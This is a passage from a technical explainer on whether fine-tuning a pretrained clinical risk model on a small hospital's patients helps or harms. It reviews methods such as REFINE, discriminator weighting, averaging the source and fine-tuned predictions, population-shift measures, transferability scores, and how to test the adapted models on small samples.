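Here $\sigma_{-i}$ is the $i$-th smallest singular value and $\eta$ sets the penalty's strength. Chen and colleagues used batches of 48 images and penalised only the smallest singular value in each batch.

The idea for the penalty came from networks fine-tuned on between 15% and 100% of a set of photographs of rooms. The more images a network was fine-tuned on, the smaller its weakest singular values became. The penalty imitates this effect of additional data when the sample is small.

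The method improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 0.8 to 3.8 points with 15% of the images, and by 0.3 to 0.8 points with all of them. It takes little compute and combines easily with other penalties, so it may be worth trying on a small sample of images. The car experiment used about 1,200 training images, but only about six for each type of car.

Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction in negative transfer, but they compare fine-tuned networks only with each other. They didn't train any network from scratch, and the source network couldn't name types of car before fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether the penalty protects against either kind of harm.

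The penalty also does not use the labels, which could be a problem when the outcome is rare. A pattern that appears only in the few patients who die would be weak in most batches, so the penalty might suppress it. Some evidence suggests that weak patterns can be useful. Completely removing up to eight of them could reduce accuracy on the full set of dog photographs, although it improved accuracy on small samples.

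### Giving less weight to unhelpful source cases

If the source data are available, a hospital can train on both populations together and reduce the influence of source cases that don't fit. The mathematical basis is an identity that turns an average over the source population into an average over the target population:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_S}\!\left[\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]$$

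The fraction, called the density ratio, measures how much more common a case is in the target population than in the source population. Weighting each source case by this ratio would make the source data resemble target data.

Nobody knows the ratio, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a network trained to tell target cases from source cases. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of both and gives a case a probability $q$ of coming from the target. For the best possible discriminator, the density ratio $r$ is then simply the odds:

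$$r = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A source patient with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1. One with a probability of 0.2, who looks unlike the local patients, gets 0.25, and one with 0.8 gets 4. Because the discriminator uses the outcome $y$ as well as the inputs, it can also reduce the weight of a patient whose inputs look ordinary but whose outcome would be unusual locally. Wang and colleagues call this method the discriminator gate.

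They added the gate to six existing methods and tested each on eight pairs of image datasets, with at most three labelled target images per class. As before, they randomly damaged many of the source images and labels. Without the gate, the methods did worse than their target-only versions in 35 of 48 comparisons. With the gate, they did worse in four, by at most 0.8 points.

The weights account for only part of the improvement, because the full method also trains the features so that source and target cases with the same label look alike. In one set of tests, the target-only network averaged 65.2% accuracy. Adding the weights without using label information raised the original method from 61.7% to 66.0%, barely above the target-only network. The full method reached 71.2%. A version in which the damaged source images were identified in advance and left out reached 78.7%, so the discriminator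 missed much of the possible improvement.

The gate has two drawbacks for the small hospital. The university hospital would have to share its records or do the training itself. The discriminator must also learn what a local death looks like from about 12 examples. It might memorise the 120 local patients and give every source patient a probability near zero. All the weights would then be close to zero, leaving the hospital with a target-only model. That prevents negative transfer, but the target-only model is the weaker baseline when cases are few.

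### REFINE: a second network beside the source features

REFINE, short for Residual Feature Integration, aims for the same protection without the source data. It keeps the source network frozen and uses it to compute a list of features, $f_{\text{rep}}(x)$, for each case. Beside it, a second and usually much smaller network computes new features, $h(x)$, directly from the inputs. A final layer $w$ combines both lists. Training on the target cases adjusts only $h$ and $w$, to minimise

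$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(w\big(f_{\text{rep}}(x_i),\,h(x_i)\big),\,y_i\Big)$$

If the source features are good, $h$ only has to learn what they lack, which is called the residual. If they are useless, $w$ can give them zero weight, which leaves an ordinary network trained from scratch. If they are sufficient for the task, $w$ can give $h$ zero weight, which leaves a linear probe. REFINE can therefore represent the better of those two models, though training on a small sample may not find it.

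Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee about this. They assume that the outcome equals an unknown function $f^*(x)$ plus noise, and that squared error is the loss. The excess risk of a model is its average squared distance from $f^*$. They consider every $f^*$ that some weighted sum of the source features can match to within $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. Let $\mathcal{E}_n$ be the largest expected excess risk of a method over all these functions when it has $n$ target cases. Then

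$$\mathcal{E}_n(\text{REFINE}) = \tilde{O}\Big(\min\big\{\mathcal{E}_n(\text{scratch}),\ \mathcal{E}_n(\text{linear probe})\big\}\Big)$$

As the number of target cases $n$ grows, REFINE's worst-case error shrinks at least as fast as that of the better alternative, where $\tilde{O}$ means "up to a constant factor and powers of $\log n$". With 120 cases, $\log n$ alone is about 4.8, so REFINE could have several times the error of training from scratch without contradicting the theorem.

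The bound behind the guarantee shows where the error comes from:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\text{REFINE}) \lesssim \gamma^{\frac{2d}{2s+d}}\; n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}\log n \;+\; \frac{p\log n}{n}$$

The first term is the error from learning the residual, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $s$ measures the smoothness of $f^*$, roughly how many derivatives it has. With ten inputs and $s=2$, halving this term takes about 11 times as many cases, ignoring the logarithm. Good source features make the term much smaller. At $\gamma=0.1$, it is about 4% of its size at $\gamma=1$.

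The second term is the error from estimating weights for the $p$ source features. With 512 features and 120 patients, it is about 20, ignoring the unspecified constant. Predicting zero for everyone would give an error below 4 in this setting, so the bound is uninformative at the small hospital's sample size unless the source model has very few features.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region, that training finds the exact best fit, and that the size of $h$ suits both $n$ and $\gamma$, though the hospital doesn't know $\gamma$. A second result drops the assumption about $h$ but holds only as the number of cases grows without limit. Neither result guarantees that REFINE will do at least as well as the unmodified source model. REFINE re-estimates how to use the source features, so it can still do worse than a source model that was already right.

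### Does REFINE avoid negative transfer in practice?

Xu and colleagues tested REFINE on seven transfers between sets of images or product reviews. The table shows the accuracies reported in the revised 2026 version of the paper.

| Source and target | Labelled target cases | From scratch | Linear probe | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
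| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL photographs | 4,000 | 48.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.4% |
| Clip art to sketches | 1,000 | 18.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
| USPS to MNIST digits | 100 | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 70.0% |
| Book to kitchen reviews | 400 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| DVD to electronics reviews | 400 | 68.5% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 70.3% |

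In the first row, REFINE closed most of the gap between the linear probe and the network trained from scratch, but it still scored 2.2 points below that network. That shortfall is about six times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the source features, REFINE is the same kind of network trained from scratch, so this is negative transfer by Wang and colleagues' definition.

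The conclusion depends on what the "from scratch" column contains, and the paper describes this no-transfer baseline in two ways. In one passage it reuses pretrained features without adaptation, and in another it is a network trained from scratch. The scores show that it was trained from scratch. In other tests, the researchers deliberately mislabelled source images before pretraining, and the baseline scored 56.0% on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the source labels flipped and 56.6% with 80% flipped. Any method that used the source features would have scored worse with so many more labels flipped.

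The failure doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows for constant factors. One possible cause is that the source network supplied 2,560 features for only 4,000 target images, which leaves a lot of room for overfitting. But REFINE had just as many source features in the tests with flipped labels, where it did very well:

| Source labels flipped | From scratch | Linear probe | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
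| 40% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 56.6% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 56.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the source features were still useful and REFINE benefited from them. With 80% flipped, REFINE matched training from scratch, while the other two methods collapsed and a version of the discriminator gate scored only 20.8%. The gate had worked despite similar damage in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, so its protection seems to depend heavily on the setup.

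REFINE failed again when the researchers used transformer networks and deliberately mixed up related classes in the CIFAR-100 source data, scoring 14.9% against 16.2% for training from scratch. Even when REFINE avoids harm, it can improve results less than another method. In a test of mismatched image sets with transformers, it scored 44.9%, slightly above the 44.4% for training from scratch, while LoRA reached 47.7%.

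The case for adding a second network is strongest when the target task depends on information the source model wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues classified cells from a human lymph node by region, starting from scGPT, a network pretrained on gene activity but not on cells' positions in the tissue. With 1,000 labelled cells, methods that used only scGPT's features had F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.29. A network trained from scratch with the cells' positions scored about 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52. A small hospital that measures something the university hospital doesn't would be in a similar position.

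### REFINE on small tables

For tabular data, REFINE is simpler. It adds the source model's predicted probabilities to each row as extra columns, then trains a small network on the target rows. A hospital could do this with access to only the source model's predictions. Fitting a logistic regression to the predicted log-odds alone would be recalibration, and REFINE extends this by also using the original inputs.

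The target samples had 100 rows per class, or 200 rows for a yes-or-no outcome, which is close to the size of the small hospital's sample. The table shows the change in AUROC from the target-only network to REFINE, first with the source labels intact and then with 80% of them flipped.

| Dataset | Sound source labels | 80% of source labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.832 to 0.852 | 0.834 to 0.832 |
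| Credit | 0.730 to 0.745 | 0.728 to 0.705 |
| Diabetes | 0.582 to 0.591 | 0.580 to 0.554 |
| Student performance | 0.857 to 0.869 | 0.857 to 0.862 |

A good source helped on all four datasets, though by no more than 0.02. A bad source caused negative transfer on three, though only very slightly on the income data. These results contradict Xu and colleagues' claim that REFINE consistently improved accuracy, AUROC and F1 in both settings. The losses are no larger than the usual variation between runs, but AUROC also fell on the same three datasets with a larger network. The number of source features can't explain these losses, because the theorem's second term is small when there are only one or two columns of source predictions.

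REFINE was still much safer than adding the source rows to the training data. Pooling the rows this way lowered the AUROC on the income data to 0.612 when the labels were flipped. With sound labels, however, pooling gave 0.878, better than REFINE's 0.852. A hospital that trusts the source records and can obtain them may therefore do better by adding them to its training data.

### Averaging the predictions

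The simplest safeguard needs no change to the training. The hospital fine-tunes the model as usual, keeps the source model, and averages their predicted risks for each patient. With equal weights, the Brier score of the average follows from a little algebra:

$$B_{\text{average}} = \frac{B_{\text{source}} + B_{\text{adapted}}}{2} - \frac{\Delta}{4}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Since $\Delta$ can't be negative, averaging removes at least half of any harm that fine-tuning does to the Brier score, and keeps at least half of any improvement.

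Suppose the source model has a Brier score of 0.090 and fine-tuning worsens it to 0.096. If the two models' predictions typically differ by 10 percentage points, the mean squared difference $\Delta$ is 0.01 and averaging the predictions gives a score of 0.0905, which removes nearly all the harm. If they typically differ by 14 points, $\Delta$ is about 0.02 and the averaged predictions score 0.088, better than either model. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, which is more likely because fine-tuning on small samples is unstable.

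Averaging the source model with the target-only model protects against both kinds of harm over a fairly wide range of cases. In linear regression, this average is the halfway model from the earlier example. It beats both baselines unless one baseline's error, excluding noise, is more than three times the other's.

A very bad model can still make an average much less accurate. In an earlier version of their paper, Xu and colleagues mislabelled 90% of the source images in three classes. The source model's accuracy was 32.3% and the target-only model's was 41.8%. An unweighted average that included the source model scored 40.8%, slightly worse than the target-only model, although the average had a higher AUROC (0.868 against 0.852). When they shuffled the labels of all the classes, the source model's accuracy fell to 5.3% and the average's to 18.2%. REFINE's accuracy was 47.5% in the first test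 and 48.7% in the second.

The algebra doesn't extend to AUROC, so a hospital that cares mainly about ranking has no guarantee that averaging will limit the harm. Suppose one model ranks a first pair of patients badly wrong and a second pair narrowly right, while the other model ranks the first pair narrowly right and the second badly wrong. Each model gets one pair right, but their average gets both wrong. This is unlikely to happen across a whole population.

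The hospital could also try to estimate the best weights instead of using equal ones. As in the linear example, the best weights depend on how well each model performs locally, which the hospital can estimate only roughly from 120 patients. Weights fixed in advance add no estimation error of their own, and the harm is halved only if the hospital uses a weight of one half without tuning it on the same patients.

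## Can comparing the two populations predict the harm?

Before fine-tuning, a hospital could compare its patients with those the source model was trained on. In the linear example, this would mean trying to estimate $D$, the difference between the populations. The main danger is harmful adaptation when $D$ is small and negative transfer when it is large. Finding that the populations are similar therefore suggests only which baseline will be harder to beat, not that fine-tuning is safe.

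### Telling source patients from target patients

One way to compare populations across many inputs at once is to train a classifier to distinguish source patients from target patients. This classifier is like the discriminator in Wang and colleagues' method, but it uses only the inputs and needs no outcomes. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out patients means that the classifier can't distinguish the populations, and an AUROC near 1 means that it can do so easily.

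A high AUROC does not always predict harm. If one laboratory reports blood sugar in mg/dL and the other in mmol/L, the classifier will separate the hospitals perfectly, but converting the units will remove the difference. The AUROC is also imprecise when samples are small. With 120 local patients, its standard error is about 0.026 even if the source sample is huge, so a value of 0.55 is compatible with identical populations.

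Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a version for clinical risk scores in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015). Their "membership model" is a logistic regression that predicts which sample a patient came from, using the outcome as well as the predictors. They applied it to a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which was developed on 1,295 primary care patients and tested on three other samples.

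| | Development | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept of the clot model | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |

Sample 1 was the most similar to the development sample, but the clot model ranked its patients least accurately and overestimated their odds of a clot by a factor of about 1.7. Sample 2 was the easiest to distinguish from the development sample, but the model's average predicted risk there was almost exactly right. The higher AUROCs in samples 2 and 3 were expected because predicted risks varied more among those patients, which makes ranking easier.

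The overestimate in sample 1 arose because only 16% of its patients had a clot, compared with 22% in the development sample, although the two samples had similar predictors. The membership model included the outcome as a variable, but this did little to help it tell the samples apart, because a difference of six percentage points in a single yes-or-no variable produces an AUROC of only 0.53. If the outcome were twice as common at the small hospital, 20% instead of 10%, it would produce 0.55 by itself.

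A larger test gave a similar result. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data on 11,931 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, from 14 trials and registries. They tested the model on each cohort after building it on the other 13. Two of the cohorts had nearly the same membership AUROC, 0.78 and 0.79, but the model's own AUROC was 0.84 in one and 0.53 in the other. Across all 14, the correlation between the two AUROCs was about 0.01.

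The membership model was better at predicting errors in average risk. Across the same 14 cohorts, its AUROC has a correlation of about 0.56 with the size of the calibration intercept, but the correlation falls to about 0.30 without one trial of 60 patients.

Building a membership model requires the source patients' records, which a small hospital may not be able to get. Debray and colleagues suggest that developers publish the mean and standard deviation of their model's predicted log-odds. Any hospital could then calculate the same two numbers for its own patients and compare them with the published ones, without knowing its patients' outcomes.

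### The same inputs with different outcomes

Other methods measure the distance between two sets of inputs directly. The best known is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\phi(x_i^S) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\phi(x_j^T) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i^S$ and $x_j^T$ are the inputs of source and target patients, $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of patients, and $\phi$ turns each patient's inputs into a list of features. If $\phi$ leaves the inputs as they are, the MMD compares only averages, so a population in which everyone is 60 would look identical to one in which half are 40 and half are 80. Researchers usually choose a $\phi$ with so many features that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions match.

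The inputs can have the same distribution in both populations even when their relationship to the outcome is reversed. Suppose a model has one input, whether the patient had a lactate test, which doctors use to detect serious illness. The university hospital tests the half of its patients who look sickest. The small hospital tests everyone who arrives while its laboratory is open, also half of its patients, but its sickest patients tend to arrive at night, when the laboratory is closed.

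| | Share of patients, both hospitals | Mortality, university hospital | Mortality, small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| Not tested | 50% | 4% | 14% |

The inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, so a classifier trained to tell source records from target records has an AUROC of 0.5, and the MMD is zero. Overall mortality is also 10% at both. Yet the source model's AUROC is 0.67 at the university hospital and 0.39 at the small one, which is worse than guessing. Comparing unlabelled records could not reveal this difference in performance, however many records there were.

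Adding the outcome to a logistic regression that predicts membership helps only if the model also includes a term for the combination of the test and death. With just a separate term for each, its AUROC would still be exactly 0.5, because each variable is equally common at both hospitals. Even with the combined term, the best possible AUROC is 0.57, because the reversal shows up mostly among the few patients who die.

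Theory makes the same division between what unlabelled data can and can't reveal. Zhang and colleagues quote a bound by Ben-David and others on a model's error in the target population:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(X_S, X_T) + \lambda$$

The model's error in the source population is $\epsilon_S(h)$. The term $d$ measures how much the inputs differ between the two populations, and it can be estimated from unlabelled records. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best single model's combined error on the two populations, and estimating it requires outcomes from both.

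### Which differences do the damage in real tables?

Comparing unlabelled data from the two populations would still be useful if changes in the inputs caused most failures. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues investigated whether they did, using five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another.

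To separate the causes of a loss in accuracy, the researchers used a source-versus-target classifier to find the kinds of cases that are common in both populations, and gave those cases extra weight. Within this overlap, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations, so any remaining loss must come from a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. The last row of the table is an artificial comparison in which they changed only the mix of ages.

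| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

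Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of them, over half of the drop came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which comparisons of unlabelled data miss.

A missing variable can sometimes explain such a change. When Liu and colleagues added how well each person speaks English to the income data, the loss between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. A hospital that finds a similar gap might gain more from recording another input than from fine-tuning.

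Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 tasks, including predicting deaths in intensive care, readmission and sepsis. The loss of accuracy correlated with the change in how common the outcome was (0.71). It had no clear relation to their measures of change in the inputs or in how the outcome depends on the inputs.

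Part of that correlation may come from using accuracy as the measure. A model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate when 10% of patients die and 80% accurate when 20% die, even though the model is the same. Either of the other two changes can also alter how common the outcome is, so the finding doesn't rule them out as causes.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether models that do well on the source population do well on the target. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, but they pooled 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in one population tends to be easy in the other. Liu and colleagues compared many models on the same pair of populations, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital choosing between source models. When they predicted income in California and Puerto Rico, source accuracy explained only 19% of the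 variation in target accuracy, compared with 84% when the populations differed only in their mix of ages.

Neither study fine-tuned models on small target samples. Zeng, Liu and colleagues did so for 7,650 pairs of US states and territories in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), so their study is the most direct evidence on whether a difference between populations predicts the benefit of fine-tuning. They wrote each census record as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then fine-tuned the network on records from 32 people in the target state.

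For predicting public health insurance, fine-tuning raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over 2,550 pairs. The average gain was 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs, so it was only about 0.2 points in the other 2,050. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model worse in many of those pairs, as the linear example predicts when the source model is already good.

But a small hospital couldn't use this pattern to decide in advance whether to fine-tune. Zeng and colleagues measured the change in the relation between inputs and outcome from datasets of 621,000 to 1.6 million people, and a hospital with that many labelled patients wouldn't need to fine-tune on 32 patients.

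### Scores that use local outcomes

Transferability scores use the small labelled sample itself. Researchers developed most of them to choose among many pretrained image networks without fine-tuning each one. LEEP, one of the earliest, works in three steps:

1. Run the source model on each of the $n$ target cases and record the probability $\theta(x_i)_z$ that it gives to each source class $z$.
2. For each source class, estimate how often each target label $y$ goes with it, counting every case in proportion to its probability of belonging to that class. This gives $\hat P(y \mid z)$.
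3. Combine the two to predict each target case's label, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\right)$$

A score closer to zero is better. The source and target labels can be entirely different, so LEEP can rate a network trained to recognise animals for use on X-rays. *Transfer Risk Map* (2025) applies LEEP to individual pixels to limit negative transfer in networks that outline regions of medical images.

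LogME uses the network's features instead of its predicted classes. It measures how probable the target labels are under a linear model of those features, averaged over many possible sets of weights. Averaging lowers the score of features that fit the labels only with very particular weights, which helps guard against overfitting.

LEEP works poorly for a risk score with a rare outcome. In the lactate example, LEEP would be −0.3235 if the small hospital's risks matched the university hospital's exactly, and −0.3244 if the risks were reversed. A source model that gave everyone the same risk would score −0.3251. A sample of 120 patients could not distinguish these values. They are so close because the source model never gives death a probability above 16%, so step 2 mixes nearly all the patients together.

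Image classifiers usually give more confident predictions, and LEEP has done better with them. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) describes earlier tests in which LEEP remained effective on small and imbalanced datasets. But which score looks best can depend on the choice of test. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), a score called GBC consistently beat another called H-score when the target was CityScapes, a set of street photographs, but consistently lost to it when the target was ADE20k, a collection of more varied scenes.

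*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) notes that only a few studies had examined this kind of score on medical images. One of the broader studies, *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), compared seven scores on 11 medical datasets. The researchers' own score ranked best on average for choosing a source dataset, but LEEP, LogME and two others were not significantly worse. LEEP also outperformed some newer, more complicated scores.

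The same study then used the scores to choose among different networks pretrained on ImageNet. None of the seven scores had a positive rank correlation with actual performance on every target dataset. Each score therefore ranked the networks no better than a random ordering would on at least one dataset, and a hospital would have no way of knowing whether the same was true for its own images.

LEEP and LogME rank source models against one another, so even a perfect ranking would not show the small hospital whether to fine-tune. The top-ranked model may still do worse after fine-tuning than a model trained on local cases alone. Neither score estimates how much better or worse fine-tuning would make the source model.

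### Transfer that works in only one direction

The MMD between two populations is the same whichever one is the source, so it can't explain results like Wu's with infant cries, where one collection was a good source for the other but not vice versa.

Coverage is one reason that direction matters. Suppose the small hospital admits only patients over 70, and half of the university hospital's patients are over 70. The university hospital's model has learned from many patients like the small hospital's, but a model from the small hospital would have learned nothing about younger adults. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that does depend on direction, reflects this:

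$$\text{KL}(P_T \,\Vert\, P_S) = \sum_x P_T(x)\log\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

With age group as the only input, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when the university hospital is the source. It is infinite when the small hospital is the source, because half of the target patients belong to an age group absent from the source.

The direction of transfer can matter even when coverage is equal, because one population may have more cases or more reliable labels. No distance between inputs accounts for either. Zhang and colleagues describe an index that uses some of this information. It divides the separation between classes in the source data by the separation between the two populations, so a source with clearly distinct classes scores better, and swapping source and target changes the result.

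Judging similarity by subject matter can mislead too. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, by Jain, Salman and colleagues, measured how much each ImageNet class helps or hurts a target task. They trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of ImageNet, and compared the results with and without each class. Using all of ImageNet gave 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Keeping only the classes related in meaning to the target classes lowered accuracy to 75.5%, while removing the classes measured as harmful raised it to 83.6%.

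Keeping only related source classes lowered accuracy on seven of the eight target datasets tested. Some of that loss probably came from having far fewer source images, so the result doesn't show that related classes are bad sources. But a related class can do harm even when it helps overall. ImageNet's "sorrel horse" was one of the most helpful classes for CIFAR-10, yet it led the network to mistake a particular dog for a horse. Measuring these effects requires the source data and took nearly 20 days on eight graphics processors.

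### When close coefficients mislead

A hospital with a logistic regression could fit the same model to its own patients and measure the distance between the two sets of coefficients. In the linear example, that distance determined the source model's error exactly. But Qin and Bai (2026) warn in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* that a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean better transfer in classification.

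A source model can be closer to the correct local model and still rank patients worse. Suppose the correct local coefficient for a single predictor is 1. A source model with a coefficient of 3 is at a distance of 2. It ranks all patients in the correct order, and although its risks are too extreme, a new slope would fix that. A source model with a coefficient of −0.2 is at a distance of only 1.2, but it ranks all patients in reverse order.

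Qin and Bai use a different measure, the probability that a source case and a target case with the same inputs have the same outcome. If the risk at those inputs is $\eta_S$ in the source population and $\eta_T$ in the target population, the probability is

$$g = 2\left(\eta_T - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(\eta_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The value of $g$ exceeds one half when both risks are on the same side of 50%, which Qin and Bai take as a sign that the source is informative. This makes sense if the aim is to predict the more likely outcome. The test is much less useful for rare outcomes, because nearly every patient's risk is below 50% in any hospital. In the lactate example, $g$ averages 0.815 even though the source model ranks patients backwards. It would average only 0.827 if the two hospitals had identical risks.

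Qin and Bai developed their method for data with noise added to protect privacy, where a classifier can do worse than guessing. They reverse such a classifier's predictions instead of discarding it. The small hospital could do the same with the lactate model, raising its AUROC from 0.39 to 0.61. But the hospital would have to test the model on its own patients' outcomes to know that it should reverse the predictions.

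## How can a small target sample show that the adapted model is worse?

To find out whether fine-tuning has made its model worse, a hospital has to test the original and fine-tuned models on local patients whose outcomes it knows and whose records were not used in training. A hospital with few patients to train on also has few to test on, so the test can easily miss a real drop in performance. Comparing the two populations cannot replace this test, because it does not show whether fine-tuning harmed the model.

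### Four models, the same patients

Four models belong in the test: the unmodified source model, the source model after recalibration, the fine-tuned model, and a model trained only on target data. Adaptation is harmful if the fine-tuned model performs worse than the unmodified model, and transfer is negative if it performs worse than the target-only model. The test includes the recalibrated model because a much smaller change than fine-tuning may bring most of the benefit, as a new threshold did at Portsmouth.

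All four models should predict for the same patients. Some patients are hard for any model, such as a healthy 45-year-old who dies unexpectedly, and a test set with several of them makes every model look bad. Subtracting one model's error from the other's, patient by patient, removes most of this shared bad luck. For the Brier score, the difference for patient $i$ is

$$d_i = (p_i^F - y_i)^2 - (p_i^S - y_i)^2$$

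where $p_i^F$ and $p_i^S$ are the risks from the fine-tuned and source models, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise. If a patient dies after the source model gave a risk of 0.30 and the fine-tuned model 0.40, the difference is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, in favour of fine-tuning. The average of these differences has a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients.

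Suppose a hospital tests both models on the same 300 patients, 45 of whom had the outcome, and the models' predictions typically differ by 10 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the difference in Brier scores has a standard error of 0.004. Testing each model on a different 300 patients would raise the standard error to about 0.020.

The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it has no value for a single patient. The hospital can use bootstrapping to get a paired interval for the difference in AUROC. It draws 300 patients at random from its 300, allowing repeats, calculates both models' AUROCs on that draw and records the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the interval is the middle 95% of the differences.

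Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. A hospital can compare the four models on all of these, but it should decide beforehand which one it will use to choose between them. With several measures and comparisons, at least one result is likely to favour fine-tuning by chance.

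### What 300 patients can reveal

How large a loss in AUROC could those 300 patients reveal? A standard formula, due to Hanley and McNeil, gives the standard error of a single AUROC $A$ from $n_1$ patients with the outcome and $n_0$ without it:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUROC of 0.75 with 45 patients who had the outcome and 255 who did not, the standard error is 0.044. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.66 to 0.84, which covers everything from a poor model to a good one.

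The difference between two models is more precise, because their errors are correlated. If both have the same standard error and their estimates have a correlation of $r$, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, so only a difference of more than about 0.055 (1.96 standard errors) is distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations and for the small hospital's 120 patients, 12 of whom died.

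| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Smallest clear difference, 300 patients (45 events) | Smallest clear difference, 120 patients (12 events) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different patients for each model) | 0.122 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.165 |
| 0.8 | 0.055 | 0.104 |
| 0.95 | 0.027 | 0.052 |

If fine-tuning barely changes the source model, the two models will correlate very closely, so the test can detect smaller losses, though such a small change will usually do little harm. A model trained only on target data shares no training with the source model, so the correlation is probably lower and the comparison less precise.

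If fine-tuning really lowered the AUROC by 0.055, a sample of 300 would give a significant result only about half the time. The loss would have to be about 0.078 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the four NHS trusts, fine-tuning changed the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020. An 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.02 would require about 4,600 patients, nearly 700 of them with the outcome.

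A hospital that finds no significant loss hasn't shown that fine-tuning was safe. If the measured change is −0.015 and the interval runs from −0.07 to +0.04, the data are compatible with both a serious loss and a useful gain. Which model the hospital should use then depends on its default. Gu and colleagues' more cautious rule, for example, kept the pretrained model unless there was evidence of improvement.

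### Testing without giving up training patients

If the small hospital held back 30 of its 120 patients for testing, it would have about three deaths in the test set and nine left for training. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing, but never tests a copy of the model on patients that copy was trained on.

The unmodified source model doesn't need cross-validation, since it wasn't trained on any of the 120 patients. *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities* (2025) makes this distinction with models that predict when people will be diagnosed with Huntington disease. It tests the published versions directly on the new data, but uses five-fold cross-validation for versions with re-estimated coefficients, to avoid training and testing on the same people.

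When the hospital also has to choose settings, such as a learning rate or the number of training steps, it needs nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the 120 patients into five groups of 24, with two or three deaths in each.
2. Set one group aside. Choose all settings by a second cross-validation within the other 96 patients.
3. With those settings, train the recalibrated, fine-tuned and target-only models on the 96, and predict the outcomes of the 24.
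4. Do the same for each of the other groups, until every patient has predictions from models that never used that patient's outcome.
5. Repeat everything with new random groups and new seeds, and average the results.

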